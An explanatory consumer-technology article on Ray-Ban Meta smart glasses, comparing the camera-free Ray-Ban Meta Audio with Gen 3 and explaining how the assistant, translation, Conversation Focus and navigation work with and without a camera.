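# Ray-Ban Meta glasses without a camera, and the 2026 Ray-Ban Meta range

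## What are Ray-Ban Meta glasses, and how do they work?

Ray-Ban Meta glasses are spectacles with a small computer in the frame. They come in Ray-Ban shapes such as the Wayfarer and take prescription lenses. The frame holds a camera, microphones, speakers and a battery, and pairs with the wearer's phone. People use the glasses to take photos and videos hands-free, listen to music, make calls, and talk to Meta AI, the voice assistant of Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. The lenses have no screen (a separate model, Meta Ray-Ban Display, does), so the assistant answers in speech.

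Meta makes the glasses with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban, and says the two have sold "millions of units". Every pair had a camera until Meta announced the Ray-Ban Meta Audio in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Meta announces Ray-Ban Meta Audio, its first smart glasses without a camera*).

### The models before September 2026

The partnership began in 2020, when Meta was still called Facebook, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Introducing Ray-Ban Stories*. The first product, Ray-Ban Stories, went on sale on 9 September 2021. Meta's *Introducing Ray-Ban Stories* (2021) lists a starting price of $299 and two 5-megapixel cameras. Gurman and Nix's *Facebook releases highly anticipated $299 smart glasses* (2021) called the glasses a direct rival to Snapchat's Spectacles and noted that they were for taking pictures rather than augmented reality, which lays digital images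 over what the wearer sees.

Meta introduced the Ray-Ban Meta name with a redesign in 2023. It announced the glasses on 27 September and began selling them on 17 October. The launch announcement, Meta's *Ray-Ban* (2023), promised "new AI capabilities". A later update, described in Meta's *Smart(er) Glasses*, let more owners ask the assistant about whatever was in front of them. The camera, which on Ray-Ban Stories took pictures for the wearer to keep, now also took pictures for an AI model to analyse.

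Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 followed in September 2025, from $379. Meta advertised sharper 3K video and up to eight hours of use on a charge, almost twice the figure for the 2023 model. Two frames designed around prescription lenses, the rectangular Blayzer Optics and the rounder Scriber Optics, went on sale on 14 April 2026, from $499. Meta said sales were by then more than tripling year over year. In June 2026 the partners launched a cheaper range without the Ray-Ban name, called "Meta Glasses", from $299. It came in three frame shapes, one of them designed with Kylie Jenner.

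The generation numbers can be confusing. Meta sometimes calls Ray-Ban Stories its first generation of glasses and the 2023 model its second, but the "Gen" numbering in the product names starts with the 2023 model. Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2 is therefore the third generation of the partnership, and Gen 3 is the fourth.

### The parts

The camera is at the front of the frame. The 2026 Optics styles have an ultrawide 12-megapixel camera, according to EssilorLuxottica's *Ray-Ban Meta Optics* (2026). Photos and videos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to the phone or turns on automatic import.

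The capture LED, also on the front, is a small white light that blinks briefly for a photo and continuously for a video. According to Meta (2026), it has no off switch and covering it disables the camera, though some owners have found ways around that. The wearer also hears a shutter sound, but Meta considers it impractical to make the sound loud enough for others to hear, so the light is the main signal to bystanders. A bystander is anyone near the wearer whom the camera or microphones may pick up and who has not chosen to use the glasses, such as a diner at the next table or a friend sitting across from the wearer.

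An array of microphones picks up the wearer's voice, and processing reduces wind noise. Open-ear speakers in the arms direct sound towards the ear without covering it, so the wearer can still hear traffic and conversation. Meta's *Listen and audio* says people nearby may hear the sound faintly in a quiet room or at high volume.

The wearer can control the glasses by hand with a touch-sensitive strip on the right arm, a capture button for photos, and a power switch. When switched off, the glasses work as ordinary eyewear. The June 2026 Meta Glasses also have an action button that the wearer can assign to a favourite feature. A notification LED, separate from the capture LED, shows when the glasses are processing audio.

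Meta says the battery lasts up to four hours of "typical use" on the 2023 model and up to eight on Gen 2. It gives no figure for continuous listening on either, but it rates the related, sportier Oakley Meta HSTN at eight hours of typical use and five of continuous audio. Gen 2's charging case holds enough power for another 48 hours.

The wearer uses the Meta AI app on a phone to pair the glasses, change settings, connect music services and read past conversations with the assistant. The phone also supplies the wearer's location, so questions about the weather work only if the app has permission to use it.

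### What happens after "Hey Meta"

The wearer starts the assistant with the wake phrase "Hey Meta," as in "Hey Meta, when was the Washington Monument built?" Pressing and holding the touchpad also starts the assistant.

A device that responds to a wake phrase has to process sound before the phrase is spoken. Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025) states that the assistant activates when the glasses "detect the wake word", but does not specify which hardware detects it or how much sound the glasses hold while waiting. Meta's *Privacy, built in every pair* says the glasses are not always listening and are active "on your command only". That makes most sense as a claim about recording, and even then it is a bit too strong. The voice notice covers recordings that begin when the wearer activates the assistant by accident, and Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* likewise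 says that the system occasionally mistakes another sound for the wake phrase and records a snippet.

Once activated, the glasses record the wearer's request. Meta transcribes the recording and collects related data, such as the length of the audio and the hardware version of the glasses. The assistant's AI model generates a reply, which the wearer hears through the speakers. By default, Meta keeps the recording and transcript on its servers for the period stated in its notice.

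The exchange doesn't involve a camera, but any background sound counts as part of it. If a bystander is talking while the wearer asks about the Washington Monument, the recording can include the bystander's words.

By default, the microphone stays on briefly after most requests, so the wearer can follow up with "How tall is it?" without repeating the wake phrase. (Music commands are an exception, to avoid interrupting the song.) The glasses record and process anything the wearer says during that time. Meta promises that they "will not react" to speech meant for someone else, but the system has to process speech to tell who it was meant for, so the glasses may have picked something up even if they don't react.

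### When the question needs the camera

If the wearer looks at a houseplant and asks what it is, the assistant can answer only by using the camera. The request begins the same way, but the glasses also take a photo and send it to Meta's cloud, where an AI model analyses it together with the question. The answer comes back as audio, and the request, photo and response appear afterwards under "Chats" in the phone app.

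Meta tells owners that these photos do not go into their gallery and that it automatically blurs any faces and licence plates in them. The photos still go to Meta, which stores them, and Engadget reports that outside contractors sometimes review such images. Meta does not specify whether the blurring happens before or after a photo leaves the glasses, so the company may receive images in which people are still identifiable.

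*Lumos*, a paper by Meta engineers (Shenoy, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2024), describes in more detail how such a system can answer questions about text in a scene, such as a sign or a label. A full-resolution photo takes several seconds to upload, while a thumbnail takes a few hundred milliseconds. But the text in a thumbnail is often too small to read, and a model working from thumbnails alone answered only 52% of the questions correctly.

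They split the work between the device and a server. After the wake phrase, the device simultaneously transcribes the question, captures and uploads a thumbnail, and recognises text in the full-resolution photo. The server then receives the thumbnail, the recognised words with their positions, and the question. A language model there writes the answer, and another program turns it into speech. Accuracy rose to 80%, and the round trip took five seconds or less on average.

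*GLIMPSE* (Ramachandran, Arun and colleagues, 2026) applied the same idea to video. Its wearable checks two frames a second, skips those that are blurred, unchanged or free of text, reads the rest at full resolution, and streams only low-resolution video to the server. It scored 72% on 208 test questions. Streaming everything at full resolution scored 74% but used about twice the power, while low-resolution video without the on-device reading scored 41%. The model also receives frames from before the user starts to speak, which matters for bystanders because the camera is already running in a video session when the user asks a question.

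Neither paper ties its system to a particular product, so the glasses on sale may differ in the details. But Ramachandran and colleagues measured their frame filter on 37.4 million frames from "production video streams", which suggests that a similar filter was already in use.

The capture LED usually stays off when the wearer asks a visual question. Meta's *Bystander Privacy* (2025) distinguishes "active capture", meaning photos and videos that the wearer keeps, from "AI features", which use the camera to help in the moment. The LED lights up for active capture but not for AI features, because Meta thinks people would stop noticing a light that blinked at every question. There are two exceptions. The 2023 model's hardware turns the LED on whenever the camera runs. The light also stays on throughout live AI, a mode in which the wearer starts a session of continuous listening, according to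 *Privacy on Meta AI glasses*, Sunglass Hut's guide for shop staff. But if someone wearing Gen 2 glasses asks an ordinary question about a houseplant, a person facing them would see no light while the glasses take a photo and upload it.

Some features need no server. Live translation works offline once the wearer has downloaded the languages. Meta also announced spoken summaries of WhatsApp messages, at first for early testers. It said it processes these "on device", but not whether that means the glasses or the phone. Ordinary photos and videos also stay with the wearer, unless the wearer shares them or turns on Meta's optional cloud storage, which keeps copies for 30 days.

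### Meta AI, Muse Spark and Muse

Meta has given three different things similar names, and press reports often confuse them. For example, Android Authority's *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse* (2026) describes Muse as "an agentic model powered by Muse Spark", which makes it sound as though one model runs on another.

Meta AI is the assistant, the thing that answers to "Hey Meta". It has kept that name while the technology underneath it has changed.

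Muse Spark is a large language model, an AI system that generates text in reply to a request. Meta released it in April 2026 and described it in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) as "small and fast by design". In May it replaced an older model, Llama 4, on the Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses, according to UploadVR's *Meta's Muse Spark AI Model Replaces LLama 4 On Its Smart Glasses*. The glasses with a screen stayed on Llama. Meta's June announcement limited the change to the US and Canada, so identical glasses could use different models in different countries. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026) reports that an updated version, Muse Spark 1.3, came out on 2 September 2026 with improvements in coding and carrying out tasks.

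Muse is an agent that runs on Muse Spark and carries out tasks for its user as well as answering questions. Meta launched it on 8 September 2026 with a chat interface much like a text thread, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Each user's Muse has its own virtual computer in Meta's cloud, with a web browser, and can fill in forms, book travel or negotiate a bill while the user does something else. It asks for approval before it sends an email or buys anything. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced it first for people in the US, on phones and on the web, and listed AI glasses only as "coming soon".

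## What did Meta announce in September 2026, and why offer glasses without a camera?

Meta announced two new lines of Ray-Ban smart glasses on 23 September 2026 at Connect, its annual conference. Ray-Ban Meta Audio has microphones, speakers and a voice assistant, but no camera. Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 follows the Gen 2 glasses from 2025 and keeps the camera.

The figures below are the manufacturers' own. Most are from Quintet's *Meta Debuts New Ray-Ban AI Glasses With Canadian Pricing* (2026), and the weights are from Gangwar's *Meta's newest smart glasses ditch the camera to avoid the 'pervert-glasses' tag* (2026).

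| | Ray-Ban Meta Audio | Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | None | 12 megapixels, 3K video |
| Frame styles | Clubmaster, Burbank | Aviator, Wayfarer, Zena |
| Colour and lens combinations | 23 | 27 |
| Weight | 43 g | 51.5 to 53.8 g (range for Meta's camera models) |
| Battery life per charge | Up to 12 hours | Up to 9 hours |
| US price | From $349 | From $449 |
| Canadian price | Clubmaster C$429, Burbank C$519 | Wayfarer C$599, Aviator and Zena C$649 |
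| US sale date | Pre-orders 23 September, shipping 13 October 2026 | 23 September 2026 |

Meta describes the Audio glasses as its lightest and slimmest yet. The retro Clubmaster and the rectangular Burbank both take a wide range of prescription lenses. An optician can adjust the temple tips, the ends of the arms that hook behind the ears, but wearers can't adjust them at home. The charging case holds four full charges, enough for another 48 hours.

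The two lines share no frame styles, so a buyer who knows a frame's name also knows whether it has a camera. Android Central's *Meta now has over 100 different AI glasses styles*, whose reporter tried all the new pairs, describes the camera-free Burbank as looking "pretty similar" to the Wayfarer, which has a camera. A bystander across a table may find it difficult to tell the two apart.

### The Aviator has a camera

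Meta announced its Aviator-style frames and its camera-free Audio glasses on the same evening, but they are different products. The Aviator is one of the three Gen 3 styles, all of which have the camera, and Meta does not offer the Audio glasses in an Aviator shape. Gangwar's *Meta's newest smart glasses are its most affordable ones yet* (2026) links to a page in Meta's own shop whose address identifies the frame as a "Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 Aviator", in Havana brown.

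It went on sale in the US on the day of the announcement, with Canadian delivery estimated for 5 October. The $449 starting price is for Gen 3 as a whole, and the Aviator may well cost more, because Ray-Ban's Canadian site charges C$50 more for it than for the Wayfarer. A limited edition in a vintage colour marks the 90th anniversary of the original Ray-Ban Aviator.

The Zena, a cat-eye frame, is the other new shape. The Wayfarer carries over from earlier generations.

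### How much Gen 3 improves on Gen 2

The Gen 3 camera is unchanged, with 12 megapixels and 3K video. Meta introduced "dynamic photos", a feature that takes several frames and picks the best, with its own-brand glasses in June 2026. Quintet lists it among the Gen 3 additions, but Android Central reports that most existing pairs with a camera will get it too. The action button, which can start Meta AI, also appeared on the June glasses.

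Gen 3 is slimmer than Gen 2 and lasts up to nine hours on a charge instead of eight. It has professionally adjustable temple tips and a new array of six microphones, which Meta says cuts more than 90% of background noise in calls and voice commands. That noise includes other people talking, so the processing should also make bystanders harder to hear. But Meta presents this as an improvement to call quality, and the microphones may still pick up sounds that are filtered out of a call.

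An update due by the end of 2026 will let the glasses record video with Dolby Atmos, a surround-sound format. TechSpot's *Meta's new smart glasses skip the cameras* (2026) calls this "360-degree video", but Quintet and Gangwar both describe the sound as 360-degree. The camera still films only what is in front of the wearer. Gangwar adds that Meta didn't specify whether older models would get the feature.

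Gen 3 costs $70 more than Gen 2 did at launch ($379), a rise of about 18%. The increase appeared in the headline of Bell's *Ray-Ban Meta Gen 3 hands-on* (2026). Two months later, in *Ray-Ban Meta (Gen 3) review* (2026), Bell called the glasses Meta's best but "only slightly better than other recent models", and judged that the upgrades cost too much.

### What a buyer gains by giving up the camera

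The Audio glasses weigh between 8.5 and 10.8 grams less than Meta's camera models, roughly the weight of two US nickels, which makes them about 17 to 20% lighter. This difference can matter because the glasses rest on the nose and ears, and people who need prescription lenses may wear them all day.

The camera may not account for all of that weight difference. The Audio glasses come in different frames from the Gen 3 models, and a Clubmaster and an Aviator would differ in weight even without electronics. A fair test would weigh the same frame with and without a camera, but Meta doesn't sell any frame in both versions.

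The battery comparison looks better still, at 12 hours against nine, but the two figures may not measure the same thing. Quintet gives the 12 hours as "hands-free use", while Gangwar gives it as listening time. Meta usually rates its glasses for mixed use, and continuous audio drains them faster, as its two ratings for the Oakley Meta HSTN show. If the 12 hours is also for mixed use, someone who plays music all day will get less. Mixed use also can't include photos or video on glasses without a camera, which may account for some of the gain. A Gen 3 owner who never took pictures might therefore see a smaller difference.

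Dolby Atmos is an improvement over last year's glasses as first sold, but it doesn't come from removing the camera. TechRadar's *The Ray-Ban Meta Audio glasses lose the cameras* counts it as another gain, but Android Central says nearly all of Meta's glasses will receive Atmos playback in an update, and it found no feature exclusive to the Audio line.

The Audio glasses also cost $100 (22%) less than Gen 3. That difference overstates what the camera is worth, because Gen 3 had just become more expensive. The Audio glasses cost only $30 less than Gen 2 did at launch, and Gen 2 had a camera of the same quality as Gen 3's.

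Ray-Ban lists a separate price for each frame in Canada. The Clubmaster is C$170 cheaper than the Gen 3 Wayfarer. The Burbank, which is closer to the Wayfarer in shape, is only C$80 cheaper. At C$519, the Burbank costs the same as the starting price of Gen 2 in Canada a year earlier, but it has no camera.

An optional extra can also cancel the US saving. Meta charges $149 for Hearing Enhancement, which amplifies the speech of a person in front of the wearer, unless the buyer has a Meta One subscription that includes it. With it, the Audio glasses come to $498, more than Gen 3 without it. Adding it to Gen 3 brings that total to $598, so the $100 gap remains between glasses with the feature, but a person who wants the glasses mainly as a hearing aid should budget for more than the advertised price.

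### The cheapest Meta glasses still have a camera

The Audio glasses are the simplest but not the cheapest. On the same day, Meta announced a new version of the Meta Adventurer, which has a camera and starts at $249, $100 less than the Audio glasses. The Adventurer is part of the range Meta sells without the Ray-Ban name. Pre-orders opened immediately, and sales were due to begin on 23 October.

The new Adventurer is $50 cheaper than anything in that range was in June. It comes with what Gangwar calls a "plug-in case", so Meta seems to have saved at least some of the difference on the case while keeping the camera. That is odd if a camera is an expensive part. Parameter, a news site, reported in June that Meta was exploring a camera-free pair to reduce costs further. Parameter is a weak source, though, and the Audio glasses were not the budget model it described.

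The Ray-Ban name probably explains much of this. In June, Meta's own-brand glasses cost $80 less than the cheapest Ray-Ban Meta Gen 2, and both had cameras. The Ray-Ban glasses without a camera cost $30 less than the same Gen 2 price. The comparison is rough because the products differ in other ways too, but it suggests buyers pay more for the brand than for the camera.

For anyone worried about being recorded, these prices matter more than the specifications. A shopper with $250 to spend on new Meta glasses can only get a pair with a camera, and would have to pay more for a pair without one.

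Meta's other September announcements also suggested a move towards more cameras. Meta added two frame shapes to its own-brand range, the Capri and the Nova, a new colour for the edition designed with Kylie Jenner, and a collection designed with the musician LISA, from $399. It planned to offer more than 100 combinations across its Ray-Ban, Oakley and own-brand glasses by the end of the year, and to expand to more countries, starting with Singapore, South Korea, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates. According to Meta, the most expensive Ray-Ban model, Meta Ray-Ban Display, had gone on sale a year earlier at $799 with a wristband that reads muscle signals. Meta kept it in the range and added new cycling directions.

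### The Muse Charm

Meta also showed the Muse Charm, a device small enough to hang on a keychain. Its owner can use it to talk to Muse, the agent Meta had launched two weeks before. Quintet's site, iPhone in Canada, compares the device to a Tamagotchi, the egg-shaped virtual pet of the 1990s, and reports that it has a 2-inch screen.

According to Gangwar, a reporter, the Charm "seems to have a built-in camera", which could let it answer questions about its surroundings. Meta had released few details about the device, so this may be wrong. Meta gave no price and planned to begin shipping in December 2026.

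If the Charm does have a camera, a person could wear the Audio glasses and still carry a camera on a second Meta device, as anyone with a phone already does. For a bystander, the difference is that people generally have to hold up a phone or a keychain to point it at someone, whereas a camera in glasses faces whatever the wearer is looking at.

### Why Meta made them

Meta told reporters that it is offering glasses without a camera because owners of its camera glasses mainly use the audio, according to Android Central. If so, many of them wear a camera all day but mostly listen to podcasts and take calls, and a lighter pair that lasts longer would suit them better.

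The rest of Meta's pitch is consistent with this. TechSpot reports that Meta compared the Audio glasses to advanced earbuds such as Apple's AirPods, and Quintet reports that Meta claimed the glasses' microphones pick up the wearer's voice on calls more clearly than earbuds do. A camera is irrelevant to that comparison, because the glasses have to compete with earbuds on comfort, sound and battery life, which are what Meta talked about.

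The claim about audio use is plausible but hard to weigh without a figure. "Mainly" could mean that most owners almost never take a photo, or that they take photos every weekend and play music every day. Only the second group would miss the camera if they switched to the Audio glasses.

Most of the press instead attributed the missing camera to privacy concerns. Henderson, in *Meta responds to smart glasses concerns by ditching the camera* (2026), and Kashif, in *Meta Releases New 'Audio-Only' Glasses To Combat Privacy Concerns* (2026), gave this reason in their headlines. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta Audio hands-on* called the product "an attempt to allay privacy concerns". The News International's *Meta's new Ray-Ban glasses put privacy first by ditching cameras* (2026) called the missing camera "the whole point". Gangwar's headline referred to "pervert glasses", an insult people had used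 for the camera models.

None of these headlines is based on a statement from Meta. The reporters seem to have drawn the same inference from the same circumstances, so the inference is only as strong as that circumstantial evidence, however many headlines repeat it.

New York had banned camera-equipped smart glasses from its courthouses earlier in 2026, and Apple had reportedly delayed its own glasses while it worked on the privacy problem. TechSpot mentions both and concludes that leaving out the camera was "clearly an attempt" to avoid such trouble. Kashif also reports that Meta was updating its older models to make the recording light harder to hide. This is probably the most telling detail, because it shows that Meta was working on complaints about covert recording when it launched the Audio glasses.

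On the other hand, TechSpot notes that Meta did not highlight the missing camera in its keynote. A company that had built a product to reassure the public would normally tell the public about it. But Meta was selling the $449 Gen 3 on the same evening, and praising one pair for its lack of a camera would have raised awkward questions about the other. Meta would also have kept quiet if it thought of the Audio glasses as headphones, so its silence doesn't show whether it left out the camera to reassure the public.

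*Meta launches audio-only glasses and Gen 3 Ray-Ban with slimmer designs* (Schoon, 2026) described smart glasses as still growing fast in popularity despite months of public backlash, with Meta by far the biggest player. Meta therefore didn't need the Audio glasses to rescue a failing product. If privacy was a motive, Meta was more likely trying to win over people who had refused to buy camera glasses or felt uncomfortable wearing them around others.

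The Gen 3 glasses support that reading. If Meta had come to see the cameras themselves as the problem, it would presumably have changed how the new camera glasses protect bystanders' privacy. Tom's Guide's *Ray-Ban Meta (gen 3) smart glasses* found more styles and a longer battery life, but the "same privacy controls".

The two explanations are also more compatible than the coverage suggests. Someone who bought Ray-Ban Meta glasses for music and rarely uses the camera still has to put up with the suspicion it causes, for example among colleagues or strangers at a gym. Meta can truthfully tell this customer that the Audio glasses are about comfort and sound, even if the customer buys them to stop being asked "are you filming me?"

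Meta has a larger reason to want such customers. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has long argued that wearable AI will replace the smartphone as the main way people use technology, according to Huamani and Ortutay's Associated Press report on the conference, *Meta bets big on wearable AI, new AI agent* (2026). Zuckerberg called Muse the "centerpiece" of Meta's outlook for AI, and Meta plans to bring it to the glasses. Nearly everyone carries a phone, including people who would never wear a camera on their face. For glasses to replace the phone, Meta needs a pair that those people will wear too.

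## Which AI features need a camera, and which work without one?

Most Meta AI features on the glasses work without a camera. The wearer needs one only to ask about something in view, such as a plant or a label, or to share or record what they see. The other features use sound, the phone's location, or an account connected to the Meta AI app, such as Spotify or Google Calendar.

In the last column below, "probably" means Ray-Ban Meta Audio has the parts the feature needs, but there is no firm confirmation that Meta offers it on that model.

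| Feature | Input it needs | On Ray-Ban Meta Audio? |
|---|---|---|
| Visual questions, including reading text aloud | Camera, plus microphone for the question | No |
| Live AI | Camera and microphone | No |
| Descriptions and volunteer help for blind users | Camera and microphone | No |
| Video calls | Camera, microphone and a connected account | Sound only |
| Food logging | Camera or microphone | Probably, by voice |
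| General spoken questions | Microphone | Yes |
| Phone calls | Microphone | Yes |
| Live translation | Microphone | Probably |
| Conversation Focus | Microphone | Probably, perhaps as a paid extra |
| Spoken walking directions | Phone location, plus microphone for the request | Probably |
| Music and podcasts | Phone or a connected music account | Yes |
| Message summaries, emails read aloud | Connected account, plus microphone for the request | Probably |

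Meta doesn't offer every feature on every pair with the right parts. For example, Meta's *How to use conversation focus on AI glasses* excludes the Ray-Ban Meta Optics styles and the own-brand Meta Glasses, although both have microphones and speakers.

Features also vary by country. *Your Meta glasses just got better at telling you where to go* (Keverenge, 2026) relays a Reddit post from a UK owner who still had no Conversation Focus in October 2026 and had lost the translation option after an update. One post can't show how common this is, but anyone buying the Audio glasses for a single feature should check that it works on that model and in their country.

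### What goes with the camera

The Audio glasses can't answer visual questions, which rules out reading a menu, a street sign or a letter aloud.

The wearer can describe the thing instead. Asking "What's the houseplant with big glossy leaves full of holes?" will probably get the right answer. But this works only if the wearer knows which details matter, and people often ask because they don't know. Otherwise, the wearer can take out a phone and photograph the plant.

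Live AI also needs the camera. When the feature launched in December 2024, MacRumors' *Meta's Smart Glasses Gain Live AI and Live Translation* (2024) described it as letting wearers talk with the AI about what they are seeing, without saying a wake phrase before each question. A cook could ask what to make with the food on the counter, then ask for a version without onions.

The conversational part of this no longer needs a camera. Meta's *AI glasses release notes* (2026) describe a March 2026 update that lets wearers in the US and Canada say "Hey Meta" once, then interrupt the assistant and ask follow-up questions. If the Audio glasses get this update, the cook can get much the same help by listing the ingredients aloud.

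Food logging can work with or without a camera. In spring 2026 Meta announced that adults in the US would be able to record a meal by photographing or describing it, and the assistant would add nutrition details to a log in the phone app. Describing a meal takes more effort than photographing it, but it isn't necessarily less accurate. For example, a photo of lentil soup doesn't show how much oil went into it, but the person who cooked it may know.

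On a video call, the glasses' camera points outwards, so it shows the other person what the wearer is looking at but not the wearer's face. Someone with the Audio glasses can use them for sound and hold up a phone for the picture, as most people do on video calls. Not having a camera matters more when the wearer needs both hands, for instance to hold a leaking pipe shut while showing it to a plumber.

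Blind people lose the most without a camera. Meta reported in 2025 that blind and low-vision users were using the assistant to describe their surroundings, find things in a room and read food labels in shops. Rehabilitation centres for blind US veterans were issuing the glasses. Slator's *Meta Glasses Language AI Features* covers Be My Eyes, a service that connects blind users with sighted volunteers, who look through the glasses' camera and help in real time. Meta added a setting for more detailed descriptions, first in the US and Canada, and extended it to live AI in February 2026.

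The Audio glasses can't do any of this. They could still read messages aloud and give walking directions, which are useful to a blind person, but a phone with a headset can do that too. A phone can also run Be My Eyes, but the user has to hold it, and one hand may already be holding a cane or a guide dog's harness.

### Calls, music and messages

Phone calls and music work the same way with or without a camera. According to Meta's release notes, wearers can mute a call or hang up by voice, and start a WhatsApp group voice chat on the phone before putting it away. They can also ask for music from Spotify, Apple Music or Amazon Music, or have Shazam identify a song playing nearby, which requires only a microphone.

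One music feature needs the camera. Since December 2025, a wearer has been able to look at a sunset or an album cover and ask for a song to match it. An Audio owner would have to describe the scene instead, for example by asking for "something for a sunset".

The assistant can summarise a WhatsApp group chat or answer a question about one, such as "What did Jamie suggest for dinner?" Since May 2026 it can also read emails aloud, in English in the US and Canada. With a connected Google or Outlook calendar, it can check when the next meeting is or add an event such as a yoga class. The Audio glasses have everything these features need, since the assistant gets the information from the wearer's accounts and speaks the answer.

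### How live translation works from sound alone

Meta made live translation of conversations between English, French, Italian and Spanish available to all Ray-Ban Meta owners in April 2025, according to MacRumors' *All Meta Ray-Ban Smart Glasses Users Get Live Translation* (2025). In June 2026 it added 14 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Mandarin. Meta had promised 20 in total by that summer.

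To talk with an Italian shopkeeper, an English speaker wearing the glasses selects the two languages and starts a session. The microphones pick up the shopkeeper's voice, and software turns the speech into text, translates it, and speaks the English version through the open-ear speakers. This is the usual design for speech translation, and Meta probably uses something like it, because the phone app also shows a written transcript.

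Live translation software can't translate word by word. In German, for example, the main verb often comes at the end of a sentence, so the software has to either wait for it or guess. The wearer therefore hears the translation slightly behind the speaker. Because the glasses don't cover the ears, the wearer hears the speaker's own voice at the same time.

The shopkeeper has no glasses, so they have to read the Italian translation of the wearer's English replies in the transcript. Meta says the transcript appears in the Meta AI app, so the wearer has to hold out a phone. Meta advertises the feature as hands-free, but that is true only for listening. With the phone in a pocket, the wearer can understand the shopkeeper but can't make themselves understood.

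The original four translation languages work offline once downloaded. When Meta introduced Hindi, Arabic, Russian, Swedish and Finnish to early testers in March 2026, it said that they needed no download. Their translation models presumably run on a server instead, so these languages may need a connection, and the phone may send the other person's words to that server.

### How Conversation Focus picks out a voice

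Conversation Focus amplifies the voice of the person the wearer is facing. UploadVR's *Meta Glasses Get 'Conversation Focus' Early Access* describes more than six years of research behind the feature, which Meta announced in September 2025 and gave to early testers in the US and Canada that December. Meta began a gradual release in 21 countries in June 2026, according to its release notes.

Meta's *AI Glasses v21 Software Update* attributes the effect to "real-time spatial processing" and beamforming, which uses several microphones to favour sound from one direction. Meta's version is surely more elaborate, but two microphones are enough to explain the principle.

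Suppose there is one microphone on each arm of the glasses, 15 cm apart. A voice from straight ahead reaches both at the same moment. A voice from an angle θ to the side reaches the farther microphone later, by

delay = d × sin θ / c

where d is the distance between the microphones and c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. For someone directly to the wearer's left, the delay is about 0.44 milliseconds. For someone 30 degrees to the left, it is half that.

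The processor then adds the two signals. The two copies of the voice from ahead are in step, so that voice becomes stronger, while the copies of the voice from the side are out of step and partly cancel.

How much the two copies cancel depends on the pitch. A 1,000 Hz tone repeats every millisecond, so a delay of 0.44 milliseconds puts the copies nearly half a cycle apart and makes the tone about 80% weaker than the same tone from straight ahead. A 200 Hz hum repeats every five milliseconds, so the same delay barely weakens it. Two microphones placed like this also can't distinguish a voice directly ahead from one directly behind, because each voice reaches both arms at the same time. More microphones and better processing help with both problems.

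This feature doesn't need a camera, because the wearer aims the microphones by turning their head. A wearer who looks down at a menu, for example, is no longer aiming them at anyone. UploadVR contrasts this narrow focus with the hearing aid feature of Apple's AirPods Pro 2.

Meta advises standing within six feet of the speaker. The amplified voice sounds slightly brighter than normal, so it stands out from the background. The wearer can adjust its volume by swiping the touchpad. Because the speakers leave the ears open, the glasses can't block the noise of the restaurant, which may be why Meta doesn't recommend the feature for extremely loud places. Meta also says the feature isn't designed to amplify whispers or faint speech in noisy places.

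The feature pauses when something else uses the microphones, such as a phone call or a video recording. Live translation also uses them, so a wearer probably can't run both at once, for example to hear a shopkeeper in a crowded market both louder and in English.

The Audio glasses can amplify a companion's voice, but owners may have to pay for it. Buyers can add a feature called Hearing Enhancement for $149. It is similar to Conversation Focus, but it is unclear whether the Audio glasses have Conversation Focus under that name. The two may be closely related, since Meta had warned that Conversation Focus might later require a paid subscription, and in June it made "expanded access" part of its Meta One Premium plan. But Meta says that Conversation Focus is for people with normal hearing and is not a hearing aid, so Hearing Enhancement could be a separate product for people with hearing loss.

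### Spoken walking directions

Hands-free, turn-by-turn navigation doesn't need the camera, as Hall (2026) noted in the headline of *Ray-Ban Meta glasses get a genuinely useful upgrade*. The article, published in the technology magazine T3 on 7 October 2026, reported that Meta had "pushed an update" with navigation, but the feature was about five weeks old by then.

It came with version 128 of the glasses' software. Gear Live's *Meta’s Screenless Ray-Bans Now Do Turn-by-Turn Walking Directions* (2026) covered it on 1 September, and Bonggolto's *Ray-Ban Meta glasses update makes them more useful on the go* (2026) did so on 7 September. Meta tends to release these updates in stages, and Keverenge described version 128 as broadly available on 6 October, so many owners may have received it shortly before Hall's article.

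Navigation works without a camera because it relies on the phone's location rather than on what the wearer is looking at. Questions about the weather use the phone's location too. When the wearer says "Hey Meta, navigate to Times Square", the glasses pick up the request, the phone plots the route with the Meta AI app, and the wearer hears each turn through the speakers. According to Meta's *GPS navigation with AI glasses*, the assistant will recalculate the route if the wearer strays from it.

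The wearer can also start navigation from the phone, which helps when a place name is hard to pronounce. They find the place in a map app, tap the share button and select Meta AI. Navigation then starts on the glasses.

The glasses don't support driving routes, so if the destination is too far to walk, Meta sends driving directions to the wearer's phone.

Before version 128, wearers could already hear directions by starting a route in another app and playing the sound over Bluetooth, or by asking the phone's own assistant. According to Gizmodo's *Meta Just Made Navigation on Its Smart Glasses a Lot More Useful*, they couldn't start a route from the glasses. Version 128 lets them do so, which is a modest improvement.

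Coverage is limited too. Meta lists the US, Puerto Rico, Canada and "select cities", and Gear Live complains that Meta hasn't named the cities. Meta's navigation page still calls the feature a beta.

The weakness of directions without a screen is that the wearer has no map to glance at if a lorry drowns out "turn left" or five streets meet at one junction. Gear Live makes this point, but also argues that spoken directions suit walking because people can keep their eyes on the road. Ray-Ban Meta glasses with a camera have the same weakness. With a camera, a lost wearer could in principle look at a street sign and ask what it says, but most sighted people can read the sign themselves.

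Version 128 also made the capture LED harder to tamper with and introduced spatial audio, which processes ordinary stereo to make it sound more three-dimensional. Spatial audio is off by default.

Version 129 added two more audio settings in early October, according to Schoon (2026) in *Meta rolling out audio upgrades, turn-by-turn navigation for Ray-Ban smart glasses*. Mono audio plays the same sound on both sides, so a person who is deaf in one ear doesn't miss instruments or voices that a stereo recording puts on that side. Audio balance shifts the volume towards either ear, one step at a time.

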